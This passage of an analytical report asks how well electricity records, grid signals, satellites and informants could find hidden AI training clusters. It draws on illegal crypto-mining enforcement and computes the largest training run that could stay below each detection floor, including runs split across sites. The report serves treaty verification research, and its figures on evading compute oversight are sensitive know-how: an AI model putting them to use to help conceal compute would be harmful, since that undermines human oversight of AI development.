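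| Germany's act | Passed in 2023 | 300 kW connected load | Federal register | Some site data |

On H100s, the 10^26 run would cross the 50 MW thresholds but not the Texas one. On GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic, it would need 16 MW, which is below every US threshold for large loads, though the proposed survey would still cover it. The 10^24 run on H100s would need about 470 kW of IT power, just under the EU's limit.

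A survey mostly identifies data centers whose owners are willing to answer it, because someone hiding a cluster would not respond and the agency can only survey companies it knows exist. It can still help a search indirectly. Once the legal data centers have reported, a utility can remove them from its list of customers with suspicious-looking loads.

### What computing looks like on a meter

Koopmanschap and Barten propose looking for a high, continuous load that differs little between day and night. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, but computers that run around the clock do not.

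A utility can roughly distinguish a cluster from an office with the same peak demand by using an ordinary bill. Larger commercial customers in the United States usually pay for both the energy they use and their highest demand during the month. Dividing average demand by peak demand gives the load factor. Suppose an office draws 1 MW for ten hours on each of 22 working days and 0.3 MW the rest of the time. It uses about 370 megawatt-hours in the month, and its load factor is 51 percent. A cluster that also peaks at 1 MW but runs steadily at 0.9 MW uses about 660 megawatt-hours, for a load factor of 90 percent.

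Many meters now record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes, so a utility can compare nights with days, weekends with weekdays, and current demand with past demand. A warehouse whose demand rises from 50 kW to 600 kW and loses its daily pattern is much more suspicious than a building that has drawn a steady 600 kW for twenty years. Utilities have used similar comparisons to look for illegal cryptocurrency mines.

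Koopmanschap and Barten argue for using meter data from what different loads should look like. They don't report a test on real customers, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate a detection floor. A data center's load also varies somewhat over the day, because cooling takes more power on hot afternoons and a site that answers users' questions is busier when those users are awake. Training should vary less from hour to hour, apart from interruptions.

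Plenty of other customers have flat loads, and they become more numerous as the size falls.

| Steady load | Data centers worldwide | Other customers that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, hospitals, hotels, heavily refrigerated supermarkets |
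| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock work |

The middle row is imprecise because Pilz and Heim's survey, the source of the counts, had no 1 MW category, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only infer that the number lies between the counts for the other two sizes. They also don't count the look-alikes separately. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and tens of thousands of supermarkets, though a typical supermarket draws only a few hundred kilowatts. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of look-alikes.

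These numbers understate how well the method works, because a utility also knows the account holder's name, the address and usually the type of business. It can rule out a hospital that uses electricity at night, for example, and look into only the flat loads that don't match the customer's stated business, whereas a satellite analyst has to work out what every building is. A cooperative utility could therefore plausibly pick out a standalone 1 MW cluster, and perhaps a smaller one that had just started up.

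The advantage disappears when the cluster shares a meter with a legitimate large customer. A 0.6 MW cluster adds only 3 percent to the demand of a 20 MW factory, and the factory's demand could easily vary by more than that as its orders change. On-site generation also leaves utility records incomplete, since the meter measures only what a site takes from the grid.

#### From kilowatt-hours to operations

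The paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating a site's computation from its energy use, but cautions that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Much of the difficulty is that some chips do more computation than others with the same electricity. The 10^26 FLOP run on H100s uses about 130 gigawatt-hours. With the same electricity and utilization, and 16-bit arithmetic, GB200s could do about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, while H20s could do only 2.7 × 10^25. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of seven unless the type of chip is known, and the site may also spend much of its electricity on inference.

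Stretching a training run over a year makes the site smaller and its cooling less conspicuous, but a year of bills would still include all the electricity the run used. This gives energy records an advantage over most other evidence, provided the utility has a reason to look at that customer.

### The rapid swings of a training run

Training has a more distinctive pattern on a scale of seconds. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate at close to full power, then exchange results, during which many of them draw less. They do this in sync, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with each training step. Inference doesn't usually show this pattern, because chips serving different users start and finish work at different times and the variations average out.

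The power swings during training can reach tens of megawatts, as they did at Meta's Llama 3 cluster. An observer who could recognize their pattern would have evidence of training specifically, which neither a satellite photograph nor a monthly electricity bill can provide.

Ordinary meters are far too slow to record the power pattern of individual training steps. If a step takes five seconds, a 15-minute reading averages over 180 of them and hides the pattern. Grid operators' usual monitoring systems are also too slow. FERC worries that fast-changing loads may affect the network too quickly for conventional systems to capture, and asks whether PJM should require phasor measurement units, which sample the grid's voltage and current many times a second. The transmission owner would install them and the customer would pay. PJM could then monitor its largest customers well, but it would have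 to know about a site before a unit could be installed there.

The swings might be detectable from farther away, because a change in one customer's load slightly changes the voltage that its neighbors receive. The relative change is at most roughly the size of the swing divided by the grid's short-circuit strength at that point, a measure of how firmly the network holds its voltage. If a third of a cluster's load swings, a 61 MW cluster on a high-voltage network with a strength of 5,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) would change the voltage by up to 0.4 percent. A 0.6 MW cluster on a local network with a strength of 300 MVA would change it by less than 0.1 percent.

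Motors and furnaces cause changes of that size all the time. But a training run's changes are regular. Five-second steps repeat about 17,000 times a day, and averaging over many repetitions can separate a weak periodic signal from random noise. Detecting a run this way might therefore be possible, at least with a sensor on the same local network. However, the effect weakens with distance through the grid, and no public test seems to have shown that anyone can identify a training run this way from outside the site.

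The signal may also fade without any attempt to hide it. Power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, so FERC is asking whether PJM should limit how quickly large loads may change. Such limits would make AI sites harder to recognize from their power use. Nvidia's newer power supplies, which have built-in energy storage, already flatten some of the peaks.

### Who can see the records

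A utility engineer might spot a 1 MW cluster in an afternoon, while a foreign intelligence agency might not detect it at all. Claims about electricity monitoring are therefore hard to compare unless they specify who is monitoring.

Sources disagree about whether energy monitoring requires cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists it among the methods a country can use without the suspected country's approval, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by measuring grid activity with devices. Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state. Both can be correct, but they describe very different capabilities. Stolen utility records could be as informative as shared ones, but an inspectorate can't plan on having them. Devices that measure grid activity would have to be close to the right part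 of the grid.

A 78 MW site would be too small to notice in China's national electricity statistics, because the country draws more than a million megawatts on average. *Verification methods* cites as a precedent economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated, but that method works only because it examines an entire economy.

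Some useful documents are public. Texas requires its utility commission to post its decisions, except for confidential details, when an existing power plant wants to supply a new large customer directly. FERC has asked PJM whether it should publish a searchable list of the grid upgrades that large loads require and their costs. Documents like these can help researchers find big commercial projects, particularly in countries with open regulatory proceedings. They are of little use for finding a site of a few megawatts, and of no use if the host government keeps the site secret.

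Under an agreement, the host could require its utilities to list every flat load above, say, 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that electricity records and photographs fail for different reasons, so each can be used to narrow the list of candidates from the other. An analyst can use addresses from a utility to choose which roofs to examine, and an inspector who sees an unusual cooling plant in a photograph can request that site's electricity bill.

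The host could still take an entry off the list. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the electricity that a substation supplies with the total for its listed customers, as utilities do when they suspect theft. Lines and transformers lose perhaps 5 percent of the electricity, or about 1 MW at a substation supplying 20 MW. Omitting a 6 MW customer there would leave an obvious gap between the two totals, but omitting a 0.6 MW customer would leave a gap smaller than the normal losses.

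## What has the hunt for illegal cryptocurrency mines shown?

The best record of governments searching for hidden computers comes from cryptocurrency mining. Miners run machines that guess numbers at high speed, and the bitcoin network pays whoever first finds a number that fits. Electricity is the main running cost, so some miners steal it, and countries with strained grids have spent years looking for them. Authorities in Iran, Malaysia and Turkey have found thousands of mines, many drawing less than 100 kW. The reference run with the lowest power draw, the 10^24 run on Rubin chips in 8-bit arithmetic, uses 90 kW. But nobody knows what share of the mines the searchers missed, and most of the miners were stealing electricity, which the operator of an AI cluster would not need to do.

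### Mines of 30 to 80 kilowatts

Iran's state grid company, Tavanir, publishes the most useful figures. From the start of the Iranian year in March 2026 to about October, it found 18,360 unlicensed machines at 2,146 sites, according to the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency. The machines drew 60 MW in total, or about 28 kW per site. The 144 sites with industrial connections were larger, averaging 39 machines each.

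Malaysia's deputy home minister told parliament that the authorities had seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*, 2026). He gave no power figure, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) lists an older machine at 1.4 kW and a newer one at 3.3 kW. At those ratings, the machines seized in an average raid would have drawn 34 to 81 kW.

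| Where and when | Sites | Machines per site | Load per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, March to about October 2026 | 2,146 | 9 | 28 kW |
| Iran, industrial connections only | 144 | 39 | About 130 kW |
| Tehran Province, since the campaign began | 104 | 14 | 32 kW |
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 raids | 25 | 34–81 kW |
| Teluk Intan, Malaysia, July 2026 | 1 | 75 | 100–250 kW |
| Nusaybin, Turkey, November 2026 | 1 | Unknown | About 65–80 kW |

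The Tehran figures come from the province's electricity distributor, as quoted by WANA, an Iranian news agency. Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026) is the source for the Teluk Intan raid, which police carried out with the national utility. In Nusaybin, the utility found a mine in a shed that looked like a repair shop, according to Habertürk's *Tamirci süsüyle kripto para ürettiler! Olağan dışı elektrik tüketimiyle tespit edildi!* (2026). The mine used as much electricity as 240 households do in a month, and the table assumes each household uses 200 to 250 kilowatt-hours a month.

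Some mines are in ordinary homes. Two Malaysian houses that inspectors visited in May 2026 were together costing the utility about 34,000 ringgit a month, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At roughly half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is a little under 50 kW per house.

### Missing electricity, complaints and paid tips

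Tavanir estimates that more than 90 percent of Iran's illegal miners use electricity they have no right to, according to Kayhan, an Iranian newspaper. Some tamper with the meter and others connect without one. Either way, the utility supplies electricity that doesn't appear on any customer's bill.

Comparing supply with customers' readings works better with a meter on each local transformer than with one at the substation. Suppose a transformer supplies 500 kW and ordinary losses are 3 percent, or 15 kW. A 50 kW mine stealing from that transformer would more than quadruple the apparent losses. Malaysia uses transformer meters, and its utility had installed 5.56 million smart customer meters across the peninsula by 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026).

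The number of mines those meters have found is less clear. A member of parliament who asked about cases detected with them was given figures of 5,133 thefts since 2021 and 41 million ringgit in losses. That averages 8,000 ringgit per theft, about what one of the two houses was costing every two weeks, so most of the thefts probably did not involve mining. The same ministry puts losses from illegal mining at 700 million ringgit a year. The energy minister also mentioned drones and handheld thermal devices but did not say how many mines were found with either.

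Tavanir looks for unusual patterns in grid data and works with the security services, but it also says reports from the public are one of the most effective ways to find mines, according to ILNA, another Iranian news agency. It pays informants 3 million tomans for each of the first ten machines at a site and less for each additional machine. Neighbors can also have reasons to complain apart from the reward. Iran International described a mine in 2025 that had caused voltage drops across the surrounding area.

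The research center of Iran's parliament concluded in September 2026 that comparing customers' consumption is not enough to find illegal mines, according to Kian Online, an Iranian business site. It recommended also examining losses on local networks and comparing electricity use with internet traffic and factory output. Customer records work badly in Iran largely because so much of the stolen electricity bypasses meters or passes through ones that have been tampered with. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal to search meter records for flat loads should work better for a cluster whose operator pays for its electricity, provided the cluster has its own meter.

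The research center also warned that some miners use power plants' internal electricity supply. These mines wouldn't appear in customer records, so the center recommended checking how much of their own output the plants consume.

### How much Iran has missed

Estimates of the total mining load in Iran differ by a factor of four.

| Source of the estimate | Mining load | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's research center | 930–1,200 MW | Bitcoin network data and a fall in night-time demand |
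| Tehran Province's distributor | Over 1,400 MW | 427,000 machines |
| Tavanir | Over 2,000 MW | More than 500,000 machines |
| The newspaper Javan | 3,750 MW | Not stated |

The highest figure, from Javan, is the least credible. Javan also reports that the authorities seized 267,000 machines in a single year, but Tavanir counts about 290,000 since 2019, so Javan seems to have presented a total for several years as the total for one.

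The research center based its lower figure on an internet shutdown. In January 2026, a week after Iran shut down the internet nationwide, average electricity demand between 3 and 5 a.m. was about 930 MW lower than before. Mining machines need a connection, so the researchers treated the drop as the mining load. This method doesn't require finding any mines, but other equipment may also have gone idle during the shutdown, and demand changes with the weather. The estimate could also be too low, because miners with satellite internet could have kept working. ILNA reported that the authorities in Tehran found a Starlink terminal alongside 110 mining machines, although one terminal doesn't show that they are common at mines.

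The center's other method is weaker. It starts from Bitcoin's hash rate, which is the number of guesses the network makes per second. Iran's share at the end of 2025 was about 10 exahashes, or 10^19 guesses, per second. The researchers converted this to electricity by assuming old machines that need around 100 watts per trillion guesses a second. The newer machine in the Congressional Research Service's comparison needs 26 watts, and machines like it would use only 260 MW to produce the same hash rate. The machines Tavanir seized in 2026 averaged 3.3 kW each, which fits the newer model much better.

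In 2026 Tavanir found 60 MW of illegal load, which is 3 percent of its own estimate of the total and 5 to 6 percent of the research center's. But the center says that Iran's hash rate fell to about 2 exahashes per second after the Ramadan war of 2026. If the load fell in proportion, about 190 to 240 MW remained, and Tavanir found a quarter to a third of that.

#### Why seizures don't give a detection rate

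Even a reliable estimate of the total load wouldn't be enough to calculate a detection rate from these seizures, because the seizures are counted over months and the estimates are of the load at one moment. A miner who replaces confiscated machines and has the new ones confiscated too is counted twice, while one who closes down before anyone notices is never counted.

The number of seizures also depends on how hard people look. Tavanir found 19,500 machines in the year to March 2025 and over 22,000 in roughly the next ten months, according to an earlier report in Kayhan. Over the same period, the maximum reward for reporting a site rose from 200 to 300 million tomans. The increase could mean that Iran had more mines, that more people reported them, or both.

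Malaysia's figures are also hard to turn into a detection rate. The energy ministry links about $1.1 billion of losses to some 14,000 illegal sites over five years, while the home ministry counts 3,049 raids over a slightly shorter period. Dividing raids by sites gives 22 percent, but that is closer to the share of known or suspected sites that police raided than to the share of all sites that anyone detected. The 14,000 can only include sites that someone knew of or suspected, so both counts omit the mines nobody noticed.

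Comparing two independent searches would give a better estimate of how many mines remain undetected. Suppose the police find 100 mines, the utility finds 200, and 20 are on both lists. The utility has then found a fifth of the police's mines. If it finds the same share of all mines, there are about 1,000, of which 720 are on neither list. Iran has some of the data for such a comparison, because its police publish a separate count of 7,556 machines seized in four months (Odoğlu, 2026, *İran polisi*). But nobody seems to have published the overlap with Tavanir's list, and the two searches are hardly independent if they share tips.

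None of these sources reports how many suspected sites had no illegal mine, so mining enforcement provides no false-alarm rate either. Without both rates, the cases can't establish a detection floor. They do show that utilities and police can sometimes find a 30 kW load when they are free to inspect the premises.

### China's missing miners

China's government banned cryptocurrency mining in June 2021. The country had hosted 69.3 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to University of Cambridge data cited by Fortune (2021), and still had about half before the ban. In the Cambridge data, China's share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3 percent in September. It was 21.1 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

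These figures come from mining pools' location data, not from inspections or electricity records. Most miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and divide the earnings. Each machine has to connect to the pool's servers, so the pool can estimate its location from its internet address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) combined location data from four pools, one of which stopped contributing in November 2021. If those pools' customers are spread across countries differently from other miners, the national shares will be wrong.

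The internet address can also be misleading, because a miner can connect through a server in another country. The Cambridge data put 3.1 percent of world mining in Germany and 2.0 percent in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. So they probably assigned at least 5 percent of the world's mining to the wrong country.

The researchers doubt that a fifth of the world's mining could have returned to China within a month, because finding or building hidden sites takes longer. They think many Chinese miners kept mining through foreign servers during the summer, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Miners have a reason to prefer nearby servers, since delays reduce their earnings.

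That explanation is probably right for some miners, but it can't be right for all of them. Anyone can estimate the network's total hash rate from how quickly it adds blocks to its public record. On June 27, 2021, the total fell to 57 exahashes per second. Machines in the United States averaged 26 that month, which leaves about 31 for China and every other country combined. By September, China alone had 30, according to the Cambridge data. Unless almost nobody was mining in the rest of the world, many Chinese miners must have shut down and then restarted. A single-day estimate can easily be off by 10 percent, but an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion.

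The Congressional Research Service cites a Cambridge estimate that the bitcoin network drew an average of 12,300 MW in 2022. China's 21.1 percent of that would be about 2,600 MW, more than forty times what the 10^26 run needs on H100s. The researchers say that underground miners relied mainly on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

But the data don't distinguish mines that the authorities failed to find from mines that local officials tolerated, so they don't measure the Chinese state's ability to search. The data are also old. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2024 survey, covering about 48 percent of the network's hash rate, in which China was not among the top five countries by power use. That is only weak evidence that mining in China has stopped, since illegal miners are unlikely to answer a survey.

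### The US count of legal mines

American miners mostly had no need to hide, yet the federal government still had trouble counting them. In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) knew of 137 mining sites. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) explains that the agency found them through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. The agency did not search electricity meter data or satellite images.

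The agency could estimate maximum power for only 101 of the sites. The often-quoted total of 10,275 MW covers those 101, an average of about 100 MW each. The agency had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites.

To check its total, the agency assumed that the sites run at 80 percent of capacity, which gives about 70 terawatt-hours a year. A separate estimate from the Cambridge data put American bitcoin mining at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours. The agency's figure falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the agency could have found nearly all of the country's mining capacity or missed a sizable part of it.

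Small mines are especially likely to be missing. The agency says they are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers and that miners often move in search of cheaper power. Truthout adds that small sites are often exempt from local permits and that details of larger ones may be in private contracts with utilities. The agency dropped its 2024 survey of miners and, as of April 2026, had not tried again to collect data on mining.

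Part of the work did use energy records, in which power plants report to the agency how much electricity they generate and how much they use themselves. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, both generation and the share used on site rose sharply after miners arrived in 2021. Such records could also reveal a cluster powered directly by a plant, if the plant reports honestly. In these cases, though, the agency already knew which plants to look at from press articles and company reports.

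An AI cluster that pays for its electricity is more like the American case than the Iranian one. Each utility knew about its own large customers, but the national agency had no existing list of them and had to rely mainly on what companies and journalists had made public. The list it compiled could easily have missed a cluster that avoided publicity.

### What carries over to AI clusters

Mines are much easier to divide than a training run. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently and needs only an ordinary internet connection, so miners can spread their machines over many buildings. A licensed Iranian miner told The Christian Science Monitor that some operators do this with rented apartments. The chips in a training run need fast links to each other, so they are normally in one place. A 10^25 run on GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic would draw 1.6 MW, as much as 57 average Iranian mines,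 and a utility is more likely to notice a single new load of that size than any one of 57 small ones.

A miner also loses less from the closure of one site than the owner of a training cluster would. If inspectors close one of 57 mines, the other 56 keep earning. Seizing a training cluster stops the run, and the owner would struggle to replace hundreds of GB200s, which are much scarcer than mining machines. A training cluster is therefore a better target for a search, even though it may leave fewer clues.

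Most of the clues that exposed illegal miners came from electricity theft. A cluster with a proper connection and a paid bill would cause no unexplained losses and would not lower its neighbors' voltage. Owners also have more reason to be careful when penalties are severe. Iran's parliament did not make unlicensed mining illegal until December 2026, according to the Russian news agency Prime, and one member of the parliament's energy committee had complained that the existing penalties were too weak. A government that risked sanctions or an attack for breaking an AI treaty would presumably be more careful than an illegal miner.

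The biggest difference is that the authorities in Iran, Malaysia and Turkey wanted the mines closed and had access to the grid, the police and the premises. If a state shelters a training cluster, its utility can leave the cluster out of any records it shares, its police won't raid the building, and an informant risks prison instead of earning a reward. A foreign inspector would therefore probably be much worse than Tavanir at finding a site of the same size.

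Outsiders could at least tell that mining in China had probably resumed, because the machines connected to pools that shared data with researchers, and the bitcoin network reveals its total hash rate. A training cluster has no reason to connect to a pool, and there is no public record of the world's total training compute. If a state hid a training cluster, outsiders would have no comparable way to tell that any computing was missing.

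## How large a training run could fit below the detection floors?

Remote detection could enforce only the highest proposed limits on training compute. An analyst could probably recognize an ordinary 10 MW data center in a satellite photograph, but a site just under that size, using H100s, could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about four months. Newer chips could do several times as much work with the same power. A country could also spread a run over several small sites, so some researchers would rather count chips than look for buildings.

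### From watts back to operations

The earlier power calculation also works in reverse. Given the smallest facility that a search would find, the largest run that could escape it is:

largest unseen run = detection floor × useful FLOP per joule × duration

A site drawing 10 MW for 90 days uses about 78 trillion joules. H100s perform about 0.21 trillion useful operations per joule of facility electricity, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.3. The site could therefore complete a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The result would be 1.8 × 10^25 at a PUE of 1.2 and 1.5 × 10^25 at 1.4.

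The right floor depends on who is looking. A cooperative utility could plausibly notice a standalone 1 MW cluster. The 10 MW floor applies to satellite photographs of sites that nobody has tried to hide. Epoch AI's public search mostly covers sites of 100 MW or more, so 100 MW is a cautious floor for outsiders who get no help.

| Floor | Duration | H100, 16-bit | GB200, 16-bit | GB200, 8-bit | Vera Rubin, 8-bit |
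|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 90 days | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 MW | 1 year | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 MW | 90 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 10 MW | 1 year | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW | 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
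| 100 MW | 1 year | 6.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

A 10 MW site with H100s would need about 110 days to match the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecasting scenario, uses the same figure. A 1 MW site would need three years to match GPT-4's compute, but it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in six months.

The 8-bit columns are upper limits. DeepSeek-V3's training reached only about 17 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak. At that rate, GB200s on 10 MW would complete 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly less than the 16-bit column shows. The 16-bit figures are probably a little high too, because Meta and DeepSeek averaged about 35 percent utilization. Using that rate would lower the figures by an eighth.

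Running for a year instead of three months quadruples the size of the run, but it also gives searchers four times as long to find the site. If they had a 5 percent chance of finding it in any month, they would find it 14 percent of the time within three months and 46 percent of the time within a year. This assumes that each month's chance is independent of the others, but repeated photographs of the same ordinary-looking roof may reveal no more than the first.

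### Which limits remote detection could police

The next table shows the facility a violator would need to reach each proposed limit. For limits on total compute, the lower figure in each range is for Vera Rubin in 8-bit arithmetic and the higher is for H100s in 16-bit. For limits on computing speed, all figures use 16-bit speeds.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Facility for a 90-day run | Facility for a one-year run | Would a 10 MW floor be enough? |
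|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, ban | Draft treaty | 0.09–0.6 MW | 0.02–0.15 MW | No |
| 10^25 FLOP, license | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 0.9–6 MW | 0.2–1.5 MW | No |
| 10^27 FLOP, ban | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 86–610 MW | 21–150 MW | Yes |
| 16 H100-equivalents, monitored sites only | Draft treaty | 0.02–0.03 MW | Same | No |
| 10^19 FLOP/s, ban | *A Narrow Path* | 10–19 MW | Same | Barely |
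| 10^20 FLOP/s, ban | *Keep the Future Human* | 100–190 MW | Same | Yes |

The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is far too low to enforce by detecting clusters. Enforcing it against a year-long run on Rubin chips would require finding a 20 kW load, less than the average illegal crypto mine in Iran draws. Satellites will not find a load that small, and even a cooperative utility would struggle to unless it had a specific reason to look at the building, so the treaty has to depend on controlling chips.

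A 10 MW detection floor covers bans on training runs above 10^27 FLOP reasonably well, but the margin is small. A year-long run on Rubin chips just below that floor would reach about half the limit, and a two-year run would reach roughly the full limit. Searchers who could find only sites above 100 MW would miss a year-long run on GB200s that exceeded the limit.

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is almost exactly at the detection floor. It would be below the floor if it referred to 8-bit operations, because a GB200 cluster could then reach 10^19 operations per second on about 5 MW and a Rubin cluster on about 3 MW.

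### Why hidden capacity is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten make the most systematic case that detection will fail before the other parts of an AI agreement do. They begin from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. From this they derive three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape from control.** No facility that inspectors already monitor breaks the rules.
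- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** All new chips above the limit go to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors find all existing chips above the limit that their owners didn't declare.

For each of these, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute limit below which a policy stops working. They expect monitoring at known sites to remain effective because inspectors can watch each chip individually. A lower limit covers more owners and costs more to enforce, but the method still works, and inspectors can cut a site's power as a last resort.

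Koopmanschap and Barten are similarly optimistic about controlling the supply of new chips. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If the limit fell far enough, a secret chip factory might become practical, but they argue that it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

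Hidden capacity differs with cluster size because smaller clusters look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that kind. The table combines judgments about hidden capacity with the power and compute of physical H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Facility power | 90-day run, 16-bit | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 190 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
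| 10,000 | 19 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Possible to hide |
| 1,000 | 1.9 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Harder still to find |
| 100 | 0.19 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | No distinctive outward sign | Harder still to find |

The most important finding is that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Over a year, such sites could perform between 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The upper end exceeds the threshold for the 10^27 FLOP bans. Remote detection could therefore enforce those bans against a builder who made no effort to hide, but not reliably against a determined state.

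Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the boundary at 10,000 rests only on Clymer's classifier test. They also describe active concealment as under-investigated. Intelligence agencies might do better than public researchers. However, IFP, an American think tank, recommends that those agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which suggests that it considers the present ones inadequate.

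The contrast between the three sub-problems is somewhat exaggerated. The first two look solvable partly because Koopmanschap and Barten count shutting down data centers and halting chip production as solutions, setting aside whether governments would accept the consequences. They also don't model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Even so, their ranking is probably right, because governments have no equivalent last resort for a site nobody has found. Since progress on the other two sub-problems may be easier, they don't conclude that researchers should put most of their effort into detection.

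### Spreading a run over several sites

These floors apply to a single site. If an operator could link ten sites without losing any work, a run could be ten times as large without any site crossing the floor. How much larger it could be in practice depends on how much work the operator loses by linking them.

The usual way to link sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training text. The sites then exchange their proposed changes to the model, combine them, and start the next batch. The exchange takes time because light needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber and larger models require the sites to send more data.

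Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers an extreme case in which 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber draw 10 GW in total. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process. The data exchange between sites would take just under a quarter of a second, of which only 24 milliseconds would be travel time. Even if the chips stood idle during every exchange, the run would take at most 5 percent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

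These figures are calculations, not measurements. They assume dedicated links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Link failures would cause further delays. There is some practical evidence at smaller scales. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

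Ordinary internet connections are a much tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection could exchange the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters in under a second. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

Researchers have reduced this obstacle by having sites exchange updates less often. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains on its own for many steps before sharing its results. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, reports that a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth and reaches similar quality on models with billions of parameters. With that saving, Epoch AI's example connection could support training a model of roughly 56 billion parameters.

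The largest example that Clark gives is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained with an open version of DiLoCo. It has 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Similar quality on a small model doesn't show how much efficiency a frontier-size run would lose over ordinary internet links, and nobody seems to have published a measurement. A loss of 5 percent is a reasonable assumption for dedicated fiber but optimistic for slow connections.

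With a 5 percent loss and 10 MW per site, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would take 65 sites of H100s. A year-long run of the same size on GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic would take five sites. A 10 MW detection floor that is low enough to enforce the 10^27 FLOP bans at single sites is therefore not low enough when a run is split across as few as five.

But more sites also give searchers more chances. Suppose they have a 3 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others. They would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one of 65 sites, but only a 14 percent chance of finding at least one of five. Finding one site might also lead them to the rest, since the sites share a network, suppliers and probably staff.

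A rule that defines a cluster by its bandwidth can miss chips connected by slow links. Epoch AI's example connection falls below the draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits per second. The treaty's broader test, whether the chips can share a workload, would still cover it. But inspectors would find that test harder to apply because it depends on what the chips are doing.

### How much several methods add up to

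A searcher rarely has to depend on one method. Suppose that, for hidden sites of a given size, photographs find 70 percent, electricity records find 60 percent, and informants reveal 40 percent. If the three methods fail independently, the share that escapes all of them is:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.072

The searcher would find about 93 percent of the sites, although no single method does better than 70.

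The result changes a lot if some owners are better at hiding their sites than others. In the table below, a quarter of the sites are carefully hidden, and each method's average success rate is the same as before.

| | Careful owners (25% of sites) | Other owners (75% of sites) | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Electricity records | 15% | 75% | 60% |
| Informants | 10% | 50% | 40% |
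| At least one method | 31% | 99% | 82% |

The searcher now misses 18 percent of the sites instead of 7 percent, and about 95 percent of the missed sites belong to careful owners. Testing each method separately and multiplying the failure rates would give a detection rate of 93 percent, but the 31 percent figure is the relevant one for a treaty partner worried about a capable rival.

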